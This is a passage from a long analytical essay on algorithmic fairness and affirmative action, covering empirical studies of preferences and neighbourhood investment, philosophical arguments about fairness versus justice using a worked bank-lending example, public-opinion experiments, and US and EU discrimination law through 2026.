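Miller's estimates are larger than earlier ones, such as Fidan Kurtulus's estimate of less than 0.1 points. He argues that this is because earlier researchers compared current contractors with all other firms, many of which were former contractors. If the effect persists after a firm stops being a contractor, this comparison understates it.

More recent evidence is much less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied a similar method to data from 2000–2014 and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even random audits by the enforcement agency made no difference. A revised version of the paper suggests that firms were meeting the rule's formal requirements without changing anything that mattered to workers.

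Weak enforcement can't fully explain this result, because enforcement was also weak in the period Miller studied. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from contracts, and in 2004 the agency reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered. Perhaps firms had by then learned to produce the required plans without acting on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so researchers will be able to study whether any remaining gains last. But the repeal affected every contractor at once, which makes for a worse comparison than contracts that ended at different times.

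Programmes differ in how long their effects last. Miller cites research on the hiring quotas that courts imposed on American police departments in the 1970s. When the quotas ended, the Black share of officers stopped growing but didn't fall. In California, by contrast, minority enrolment at the top campuses fell sharply in the first year of the ban. One difference is that a workforce changes slowly as people join and leave, whereas a university selects a new class every year. Another is that Berkeley's preference mostly meant accepting a lower mark on the same index, so it hadn't changed how the university judged applicants by the time it was withdrawn.

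Miller's study also measures whom firms employed, not who was qualified. If employers only got better at finding qualified Black workers who were already there, the decision system improved but the base rate did not change.

### Paying for better circumstances

Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, provides the clearest evidence that investment can change people themselves. In the 1990s it enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in five cities and used a lottery to offer some of them vouchers for private rent. One group could use the vouchers only in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10% of people were poor.

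*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records. Children who were under 13 when their family moved with this restricted voucher earned $3,477 (31%) more a year in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. They were also more likely to go to college. Children who moved as teenagers did no better, and possibly a little worse, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives at a bad age. The parents' earnings didn't change.

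A lottery decided who got the offer, so the result is stronger evidence than most in this field. It supports the subsidy models' assumption that spending can improve a group's prospects, not just make its members look better. It also agrees with Bakker and colleagues' finding on children who moved between counties. *Pipeline Interventions* shows that a late programme can beat an early one if it is cheap and effective enough. But late neighbourhood programmes seem not to work at all, so a lower cost would not justify them.

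Not all spending works this well. When California's ban took effect, the university set up outreach programmes in mostly minority schools to replace some of what it had lost. Bleemer notes that they wound down after 2001 with little evidence of success. He doesn't say why they failed, but a few years of outreach to teenagers changes much less in a student's life than a different childhood would. Institutions that propose investment as a substitute for a preference should expect to spend much more and wait longer than the university did.

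### What changes when an algorithm selects

Wisconsin has one of the few predictive systems that researchers have evaluated by what happened to people afterwards. It estimates each student's chance of finishing high school and labels some students as at risk so that schools can help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of records to compare students whose scores were just above or below the threshold between labels. The predictions ranked students accurately. Being labelled at risk may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

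Wisconsin's system predicted risk successfully, but the predictions did not turn into benefits for students. Labelling a student as at risk helps only if it leads the school to do something that works, and schools with many struggling students may have little to offer beyond what they already do. Models of targeted help generally assume that an effective programme exists and are used to decide who should get it.

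We know much less about affirmative action carried out by an algorithm. Berkeley's index was a simple formula with separate cutoffs for two groups, so the California results are probably some evidence of what separate thresholds would do. But students knew how the university judged them and could work on their grades and test scores, whereas many loan applicants have little idea which factors a credit model uses. If people can't tell that a lower threshold has improved their chances, they have no reason to respond by becoming more qualified, and the effects Coate and Loury hoped for and feared may both be small.

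Unlike Berkeley's formula, a learning system could also change in response to its own decisions. A lender that accepts more people from group B collects repayment records it would not otherwise have, and a model retrained on them might predict the group's repayment more accurately. That would be an automated version of the change Miller attributes to employers, and it could outlast the preference. But if the new records contain many defaults from people who should not have had loans, the model might give lower scores to everyone who resembles them. None of the studies described here follows a lender through this process, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

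## Whether changes outside the model count towards fairness

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan every year. In group A, 500 would repay, and the bank's model wrongly rejects 100 of them. In group B, 300 would repay, and the model wrongly rejects 120 of them. The false negative rate is 20% in A and 40% in B. The bank keeps the model but also pays for business training and small grants in the neighbourhoods where most of group B lives. In ten years, this programme will raise B's base rate, the share of applicants who would repay, from 30% to 50% and close the gap in false negative rates.

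Even if the programme works exactly as planned, which real programmes often don't, people can disagree about whether the bank's lending is fair. One view is that it is unfair today and will be fair in ten years. Another is that the bank already runs a fair system, because it is removing the cause of its model's errors. A third is that the programme is charity, and that fairness concerns only how the bank treats applicants. People who hold these views can agree on every fact about the bank but disagree about whether fairness is a property of a model, a decision or an institution's conduct over many years.

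### The case for looking beyond the model

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) makes the fullest argument for counting the programme. Green borrows a distinction from law and philosophy between formal equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, and substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that gave people different prospects before that moment. He argues that research on algorithmic fairness has mostly pursued formal equality because it examines each decision in isolation.

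Green illustrates this problem using the example of tools American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. A perfectly accurate tool would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. Judges who followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants before trial, because Black defendants reoffend at higher rates, a difference Green attributes to past and present discrimination. The courts would in effect punish Black communities for conditions others had imposed on them, and the tool would make this look fair.

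Green proposes two kinds of reform. A "relational" reform reduces the disparity before anyone makes a decision, for example by widening access to education and affordable housing, which lowers crime. A "structural" reform reduces how much depends on the decision. He cites several American jurisdictions that stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. In university admissions, the relational reform would be better schooling for Black pupils, and the structural one more ways to live comfortably without a degree. The bank's programme is relational. A structural reform would make a refusal less harmful, perhaps through a small starter loan for everyone the bank turns down.

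Only relational reform can remove the conflict between fairness criteria that Green says his approach escapes, and only once it has equalised the base rates. Structural reform leaves the conflict in place but makes it matter less. In the meantime the bank still has to set a threshold, and Green's argument doesn't determine where. He accepts that his approach offers reformers a series of questions rather than a precise plan, and that people who see no unjust hierarchy behind a disparity will answer those questions differently.

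Kusner and colleagues designed the method for limiting privilege when allocating calculus classes. They argue that the usual approach, constraining a model's predictions, often does too little and comes too late, because members of disadvantaged groups have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the training data.

In autumn 1973, graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argue in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the outcome can still be unfair, because upbringing and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If so, the remedy is to change those causes, since the departments' decisions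 were already even-handed.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, reach a similar view through political philosophy. "Ideal" theory describes a perfectly just world and aims to correct departures from it. "Non-ideal" theory starts from an actual injustice, looks for its causes, and asks who should do what about them. They think that most fairness criteria apply ideal theory on a small scale, because the designer makes the groups' rates match on the grounds that they would match in a just world.

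Requiring a model to select groups at equal rates without looking at causes can backfire. In one experiment with real data on admissions to a computer science graduate programme, a model had to admit men and women at equal rates without seeing anyone's gender. It met the target by favouring applicants in subfields that were already popular with women, such as human–computer interaction. This put women who applied in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning, at a disadvantage.

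On their reading, the impossibility theorems show only that a decision-maker in an unjust society can't remove every disparity at once through its predictions. The bank in the test case also has a budget to work with.

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that it makes little sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because what happens to people depends on the whole organisation that uses it. He cites research on Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the score was more biased than the judges. Within each county, Black and white defendants gained about equally. An audit of the score or of any single court would have missed this disparity.

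Some scholars want to make redress the purpose of the system. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang called for "algorithmic reparation" in 2021, and *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) describes several similar proposals. Under these proposals, courts could lower the risk scores of people from groups that the police have watched too closely, and algorithms could estimate what a government owes for past housing discrimination or design lending programmes to make up for it. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) starts from the related complaint that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

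Reparation and Green's kind of reform overlap, but either can happen without the other. If the bank had refused to lend in B's neighbourhoods for decades, paying the families it refused would be reparation even if B's base rate never changed. A programme that raised the base rate only by training newcomers to those neighbourhoods would not be reparation, because the newcomers were not the people the bank refused.

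### A separate standard for predictions

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a predictive model must meet a moral standard of its own, distinct from the standards for decisions people make with it. They reject the choice between building a just society and simply building an accurate model. On their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

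Suppose part of the bank's gap arises because its model relies on mortgage and credit card records, which few members of B have. Adding rent and phone payments would cut the number of good applicants the bank rejects in B from 120 to 90, with no effect on A. As long as the bank leaves those data out, its predictions are unjust, regardless of how much is spent on training.

Now suppose the bank adds the data but still rejects 30% of B's good applicants, because its predictions about them are pulled towards B's lower average, as Reich described. If the bank could reduce the remaining gap only by making its predictions about A much worse, the model meets the principle.

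Lazar and Stone argue that how serious an injustice is also depends on its cause. Poor performance is worse if it comes from training a model on an unjust past, and less serious if it is an innocent statistical artefact. One such artefact is "inframarginality", where error rates differ only because the groups have different spreads of risk on either side of a shared threshold. But the gap that remains at the bank could have both causes. It follows arithmetically from B's lower average, which may itself be the result of discrimination. Judging how unjust the gap is therefore requires finding out why members of B repay less often, so applying the standard takes a good deal of social history, even though the standard is separate from social policy.

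Lazar and Stone accept that just outcomes matter more than just predictions. They separate the two partly to avoid a circular argument. A bank that justifies a refusal by pointing to its model's prediction can't justify the prediction by pointing to the good that its refusals will do. They suggest testing models across a range of reasonable thresholds. The designers would then be responsible for the predictions, and the people with authority to make decisions would choose the threshold.

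### Fairness, justice and authority

A sceptic could agree with everything Green says about schools and housing and still object that making society just is a separate task from treating loan applicants fairly. Green's best answer is that governments already use fairness tests to decide whether to adopt an algorithm at all. A test meant to settle that question must cover what will happen to people once the algorithm is in use.

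Some of this dispute is about words, since the bank could call its model unfair and its programme just without changing what it does. But the words matter once a regulator acts on them. The bank gets no credit for the programme if a certificate of fairness covers only the model. A certificate that also covers the programme could remain in place even as the model got worse.

The line between an unfair decision system and an unjust society is also hard to draw. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that predictions can be equally accurate for every group and still forecast bad outcomes far more often for disadvantaged people. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, build on his argument with the example of a bank that lends only to the wealthy. Its decisions are highly accurate, because wealthy borrowers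 can usually repay even if their investment fails. But people from poorer families never get the loan that might have made them better off. Measuring the bank's errors more carefully would not settle whether this is unfair treatment or fair treatment in an unjust society.

A second worry, raised by Lazar and Stone, is that engineers who adjust models to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Narayanan shares this concern, although he wants much broader reform than they do. In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of them. Narayanan considers this unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities. But he doubts that any definition of fairness can establish how much of a country's past injustice one company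 should remedy, and he would leave that to democratic politics. He also recalls Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness techniques might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance when people noticed.

This objection is stronger against hidden changes to a model than against open programmes. A bank that quietly adjusts its scores is making social policy where few people can see it, whereas a training programme has a budget and a list of recipients. A private bank needs no more of a mandate to spend its own money on training than to give to charity, but a public agency spends taxpayers' money, so it should have a legislature's approval. Green would give disadvantaged communities a significant voice in judging whether a disparity is unjust. That seems right, but it doesn't fully settle who has the authority to decide, since members of those communities disagree with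 one another and the people who would pay also have a claim to be heard.

It is harder to say whether the bank *must* act than whether it may. Fazelpour and Lipton ask how much of a hiring disparity an employer is responsible for when discrimination in education came first, and they note that the usual fairness criteria don't settle this. Plausibly, an institution owes more if it helped cause the gap. On this view, a bank that refused for decades to lend in B's neighbourhoods would have a duty to fund the programme, but for a bank that opened last year, funding it would be generous rather than required.

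### Applicants who cannot wait

If the gap in false negative rates shrinks by two percentage points a year while B's base rate rises by the same amount, then over the decade the bank will reject about 400 good applicants from B whom it would have accepted at A's error rate. Most of them will gain nothing from the equality that arrives in year ten, since someone who needed a loan at 30 to open a shop may no longer have a use for one at 40.

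Schwöbel and Remmers would judge the bank's policy by its long-term effects as well as its current error rates, and by that standard the programme could be excellent. But even if the long-term result is good, those 400 people still have a complaint, because the bank treated them worse than it treated equally reliable people in group A, and it can't make up for that by treating other people well later.

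The bank could, however, lower its threshold for B while the programme takes effect. Suppose borderline applicants in B repay half the time. To reach the 400 good applicants, the bank would also have to accept about 400 who default. If it earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $150 on each default, as in the earlier example, it would lose about $20,000 over ten years. That is little compared with the cost of training a neighbourhood. A better reason to hesitate is that the loans might harm the 400 people who default. The bank would also be favouring borderline applicants from B over people in A with the same score, which some consider unfair in itself and the law may forbid.

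Some changes outside the model work much faster than training programmes. A starter loan or a right of appeal to a member of staff would help people whom the bank refuses this year. Narayanan argues that a lack of protections such as explanations and appeals explains many algorithmic harms that the language of discrimination doesn't capture. He cites a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which caused a scandal that brought down the government. The complaint about waiting therefore applies only to slow programmes.

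Companies can also use promises about the distant future as an excuse. Fazelpour and Lipton complain that companies already use fairness metrics to deflect criticism. They mention the hiring company pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one metric, demographic parity. Narayanan adds that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

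A bank could use a training programme in the same way and at less risk, because nobody would know for years whether it had worked. The University of California's outreach to mostly minority schools, for example, wound down with little evidence of success. The possibility of abuse is a reason to report on the model and the programme separately, but it doesn't make good programmes worthless, just as misleading audits don't make error rates meaningless. The bank could publish its error rates every year, fix whatever it can in the model now, and claim credit for the programme only as B's measured base rate rises. Even people who share Green's aims can use Lazar and Stone's standard to criticise the bank today.

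A standard that covers only the model can also become an excuse. A bank that had done everything its data allowed could say it had nothing more to do, while still rejecting 30% of group B's good applicants and 20% of group A's. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list unequal performance between groups among the recurring shortcomings of predictive systems, and argue that algorithmic interventions can't fix it.

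### Equality by levelling down

The bank could equalise its false negative rates much more quickly by refusing, at random, a quarter of the applicants it now accepts from group A. It would then reject 200 of A's 500 good applicants, or 40%, the same rate as in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit used such cases to challenge the view that equality is good in itself. On that view, the change is an improvement in at least one respect, even though it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

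Levelling down can satisfy criteria that only compare groups just as well as a real improvement can, since false negative rates are equal whether both are 40% or both are 20%. Fazelpour and Lipton make a related point about a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats all groups alike but still wrongs the defendants, because each had a right to a proper review. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, levelling down doesn't count in the bank's favour, because the test is whether the model could do better for B, and refusing good applicants from A does nothing for B.

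Changes in the population can also level down. In the three-result hiring example, employers could end up applying the strict standard to everyone. The base rates would be equal and the criteria would no longer conflict, but A would be worse off and B no better off. Anyone who counts such changes as fairness therefore needs a further condition, such as Bynum and colleagues' rule that no group's expected outcome may fall.

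That rule can be too strict. If the bank can make only 600 loans a year, it can't lend more to B without lending less to A. Since members of B gain, the change is redistribution rather than levelling down. People can also lose something they had no claim to. If the bank had been lending to unreliable members of A because they knew the manager, ending the practice would leave A worse off and B no better, yet most people would call it fairer. The random refusals are objectionable because reliable applicants lose loans they had a good claim to and nobody gains.

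### Predictions, decisions and the system over time

Much of the disagreement about the bank disappears if we ask three separate questions.

| What we are judging | Question | The bank today | The bank in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Could the model do better for B without a disproportionate loss for A? | Yes, if it leaves out useful data | Depends on the data and methods then available |
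| Decisions | Do equally reliable applicants have the same chance of a loan? | No, 80% in A and 60% in B | Yes |
| The system over time | Is the bank reducing the disadvantage behind the gap? | Yes, while B's current applicants bear the cost | Yes, if the gap stays closed |

Green could agree with Lazar and Stone on every cell of the table. The programme counts towards the fairness of the system from the day it begins to work, but towards the fairness of decisions only as error rates converge. It doesn't justify keeping a model that the bank could improve now.

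People still disagree about what equal treatment requires of a score. Some think that calibration is enough for fairness, so if the bank's scores are calibrated, its lending was never unfair and the programme has nothing to correct. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues against this view by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring, where we don't usually think that a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias. It concludes that we should be open in principle to correcting unequal error rates after a model has produced its scores.

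People also disagree about trading present wrongs against future benefits. Suppose the bank could afford either to lower its threshold for B now or to spend the same money on reaching parity a year sooner. Someone who cares about total results would choose the option that helps more people. Someone who thinks each reliable applicant has a claim to equal treatment would correct the decisions first, even if fewer people benefited. Better forecasts of what the programme will achieve can't settle this disagreement or determine how much an institution owes for a gap it didn't create.

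### What the public thinks

If such questions belong to democratic politics, public opinion matters. Lima and colleagues ran two online experiments in the United States, in which 598 people read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview and 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. The researchers randomly varied how the algorithm chose between people with similar qualifications or criminal records. An "affirmative" version favoured historically marginalised groups, a "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and a "fair" one treated all groups equally. A control group learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups. The descriptions avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory" and named no particular group.

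Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. The table shows how the average rating differed from the control group's.

| Algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all groups equally | +0.67 | +1.14 |
| Favours marginalised groups | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| Favours privileged groups | −1.44 | −1.09 |

In hiring, participants clearly preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one. In bail, the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

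In the hiring study, each step towards the liberal end of a five-point political scale widened the gap in support between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms by about 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. Race made no clear difference in that study. Politics had no clear effect on how people compared the bail algorithms, but race did. Non-White participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm 0.79 points fairer than White participants did.

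The abstract reports that liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, but the detailed results don't support this for perceived fairness. In hiring, the fair algorithm scored about 1.2 points higher than the affirmative one, and this gap barely changed with participants' politics. In bail decisions, the gap was about 2 points overall, and the differences by race imply that it was more than 1 point even among non-White participants.

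Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. Liberal participants named more groups as marginalised. But telling participants about past discrimination did not change their views of any of the algorithms, although in the bail study it led them to rate existing bail decisions as less fair. People can apparently become more critical of a system without becoming more supportive of preferences as the remedy.

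The sample leaned slightly liberal, and two-thirds of it was White. The experiments also tested only preferences between similar people, and did not cover spending to change anyone's qualifications. They therefore don't show whether someone who objects to a lower threshold for group B would be happy for the bank to pay for training in B's neighbourhoods, or would see that as favouritism too.

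## What discrimination law permits

A policy that works in the models and has public support may still be illegal. In the models, a policy's merit depends mostly on its effects on each group, but under discrimination law the first question is usually whether an institution treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.

Four designs cover most of the policies described so far. An institution can set a lower threshold for group B, prefer a member of B when two candidates are equally good, reserve a subsidy such as free training for B, or invest in everyone who has a low income or lives in a poor neighbourhood. If B is a racial group or one sex, the legal position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

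| Design | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for B | Unlawful in lending, hiring tests and university admissions | Very likely unlawful |
| Tie-break in B's favour | Unlawful in lending and admissions; an employer with a valid affirmative action plan may have a defence | Lawful if national law allows it and each candidate gets an individual assessment |
| Subsidy reserved for B | For-profit lenders may not reserve credit by race or sex; other private schemes risk lawsuits | Easier to defend than a quota, especially for training |
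| Investment by income or neighbourhood | Generally lawful, unless the criterion is a deliberate stand-in for race or sex | Generally lawful |

### Treatment and effects in American law

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing in 2015. The law protects white people and men, as well as minorities and women, from both kinds of discrimination.

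Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, point out that machine-learning researchers often use legal terms too loosely, calling any use of race in a model disparate treatment and any difference in outcomes disparate impact. In law, disparate treatment depends on the institution's motive, and a difference in outcomes is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The institution then loses if it has no good justification for its rule, or if the challenger can point to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business about as well.

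The bank that uses a common threshold of 0.6 and accepts a larger share of A than of B could defend the threshold as its break-even point. A challenger would have a stronger case if it showed that the bank could make fewer mistakes about B by counting rent payments. Disparate impact law can therefore push a bank to improve its model, but it doesn't oblige the bank to lend at a loss or to pay for anyone's training.

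The doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact can also conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

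### Universities and employers

The Supreme Court had restricted preferences in admissions before it ended most of them. In 2003 it struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150, but allowed the university's law school to consider race as one part of an individual assessment. Berkeley's separate marks for guaranteed admission, described earlier, would have failed that test.

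In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. It also reasoned that because places are limited, preferring some applicants disadvantages others. A university may still give an applicant credit for, say, the courage she showed in overcoming discrimination, as long as it judges her as an individual. The Court also left room for governments to use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

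Employers come under a different statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which permits some voluntary affirmative action plans. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a plan at an aluminium plant that reserved half the places in a craft training programme for Black workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld a Californian county's decision to promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs at the time. To adopt such a plan, an employer needs evidence of a "manifest imbalance" in its workforce, and the plan must be temporary and must not unnecessarily harm other workers' rights.

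These plans don't permit the group-specific thresholds in the models. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

*SFFA* did not overturn the employment cases, but its reasoning makes them less secure. In 2025 the Court held in *Ames v. Ohio* that members of a majority group need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. An executive order issued that January directs the federal government to end what it calls illegal preferences. An employer that adopted a plan like the county's would now face considerable legal risk.

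Subsidies reserved for one group can also be unlawful outside employment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a contest that offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found the contest probably violated an 1866 law that bans racial discrimination in contracts.

### Whether correcting a model is affirmative action

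Most techniques for making algorithms fairer use group membership. In *Affirmative Algorithms: The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argue that courts would probably treat the leading techniques as affirmative action. They compare setting separate credit thresholds by race to the 20 points Michigan added to minority applicants' admissions scores, since both are numerical adjustments for race. A good purpose doesn't make such an adjustment legal. In 2007 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle school assignment system that used race only as a tiebreaker and did so to integrate schools.

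They consider three defences for using race in a model. The first is that race is only one of many inputs, but the Supreme Court struck down Michigan's points system even though it also counted grades, test scores, essays and much else. The second is that a developer can use race while training the model and leave it out when making decisions. They think this is safer, but warn that the result can still amount to disparate treatment. The third is to use stand-ins for race, such as names. A court might recognise that these represent race, and institutions could easily abuse them.

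According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024), the legal scholar Pauline Kim thinks that many corrections to models are not affirmative action. She argues that a model may pass legal scrutiny if it uses group membership only in training. For example, a developer could give more weight to examples from a minority group so that the model makes fewer mistakes about its members. In her view, this removes bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair. It may also leave the majority no worse off, in which case nobody has received a preference.

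Kim also reads *Ricci* more narrowly than some computer scientists do. According to Xiang and Raji, scholars who share her reading stress that many of the firefighters had spent considerable time and money preparing for the test. Most people whom an algorithm scores have not spent time or money preparing for a particular version of the model.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the answer depends on the technique. Ho and Xiang's argument is strong when applied to separate thresholds, which give two people with the same score different decisions because of their race. Kim's argument is stronger for improvements in data and training, especially when everyone then faces the same model. If the bank asks all applicants about their rent payments, it gives B no preference, even if B gains the most. Reich's experiment, in which only the less educated group supplied extra information,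 would be harder to defend if the groups were racial.

Ho and Xiang propose another legal justification for techniques that do count as affirmative action. Courts have allowed governments to favour minority-owned contractors, sometimes by accepting higher bids from them, if the government can show that it contributed to the disparity. An institution could likewise estimate how much its own discrimination had lowered a group's scores and raise them by that amount. Ho and Xiang suggest that Michigan's 20 points might have been defensible if the university had shown that its preference for the children of alumni put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average.

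That example looks doubtful since *SFFA*, because preferring alumni's children was not clearly illegal. The general approach still fits the exception the Court left for identified discrimination, but it would help few of the institutions in the models. A bank that opened last year, for example, has no past discrimination to correct. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that no single institution is responsible for much of the inequality, and that their approach would not address it.

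Jason Bent looks to employment law instead. As Ho and Xiang summarise it, his *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) concludes that fairness techniques are most plausibly justified as a voluntary employer plan. An employer would then not have to prove its own past discrimination. But this justification would not help lenders or universities, and the ban on adjusting test scores would still rule out some techniques.

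### Special purpose credit programmes

Until July 2026, American law gave lenders an unusual way to make something very close to the investment in the lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but exempts "special purpose credit programmes" that meet social needs. A bank could write a plan for a programme restricted to, say, Black business owners who would probably be refused a loan or offered worse terms under the bank's usual standards. The bank in the earlier example could have used such a plan to lend to applicants from B who scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

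The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the rules under this law. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now prohibits using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a programme that a for-profit lender offers or takes part in. The summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page refers to "creditors" in general, but the text of the rule applies this ban only to for-profit organisations.

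A for-profit lender can still restrict a programme by age, religion, marital status or receipt of public assistance, but only if it has evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that trait. Consumer groups objected that a lender would in effect have to confess to discrimination, which no lender would do. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, concludes that the rule practically eliminates programmes by for-profit lenders.

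The CFPB based the stricter conditions on a 1976 congressional report, which described the exemption as for people who "would effectively be denied credit" without it. Opponents replied that the same Congress had discussed these programmes under the heading of affirmative action, and that only Congress could withdraw what it had allowed. The CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged. In June it withdrew its 2020 guidance on designing programmes, which it considered outdated and inconsistent with the new rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs* (2026).

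The same rule removes disparate impact from the regulation. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans only intentional discrimination. On that reading, a lender does not break this law by keeping a model that wrongly rejects more of B's good applicants, even if a better model is available. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. Another executive order of 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact wherever possible, but an order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII still allows these claims.

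A lender can still design a programme for people with little credit history, an example the CFPB gives. It can also advertise to one group without breaking the rule against discouraging others from applying. A neutral criterion becomes unlawful if the lender chose it as a stand-in for a protected trait in order to help or harm people with that trait. A bank that picks neighbourhoods because they are poor therefore faces much less legal risk than one that picks the same neighbourhoods because most of their residents are Black.

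The courts have not yet decided whether the new rule is valid. Fair housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

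### Colorado's abandoned exemption

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. Its definition of the term excluded systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This exclusion would have covered finding more applicants from group B, but probably not choosing them by a lower standard. As a state law, the Act could not have overridden federal law in any case.

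The Act never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Byte Back, 2026). It drops all references to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive, so the exemption is gone too. Colorado's existing discrimination laws will apply to automated decisions instead (DLA Piper, 2026).

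### Positive action in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An institution can defend such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. "Positive action" is the EU's term for measures that make up for a group's disadvantages, from advertising and training to quotas. EU law generally allows member states to permit these measures but doesn't require them to, and some states don't extend the permission to private companies.

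The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has set strict conditions for preferences in selection. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a manager's job, and the employer chose the woman because women were under-represented at that pay grade. The Court found this unlawful because the rule gave women automatic priority. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule with what lawyers call a "saving clause", which let the employer choose a man if there were reasons specific to him.

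A preference can break a tie between candidates of roughly equal merit, but only after an individual assessment of each. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The measure must also be proportionate to the under-representation it addresses. Nearly all the Court's cases on such preferences concern sex and employment, so it is less certain how it would treat race or lending.

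In applying EU law, the Court has been more lenient about investing in a particular group before selection than about preferring its members in hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed a German state to reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented. In *Lommers* (2002), it allowed a Dutch ministry to reserve subsidised nursery places for its female staff, as long as fathers raising children alone could use them on the same terms.

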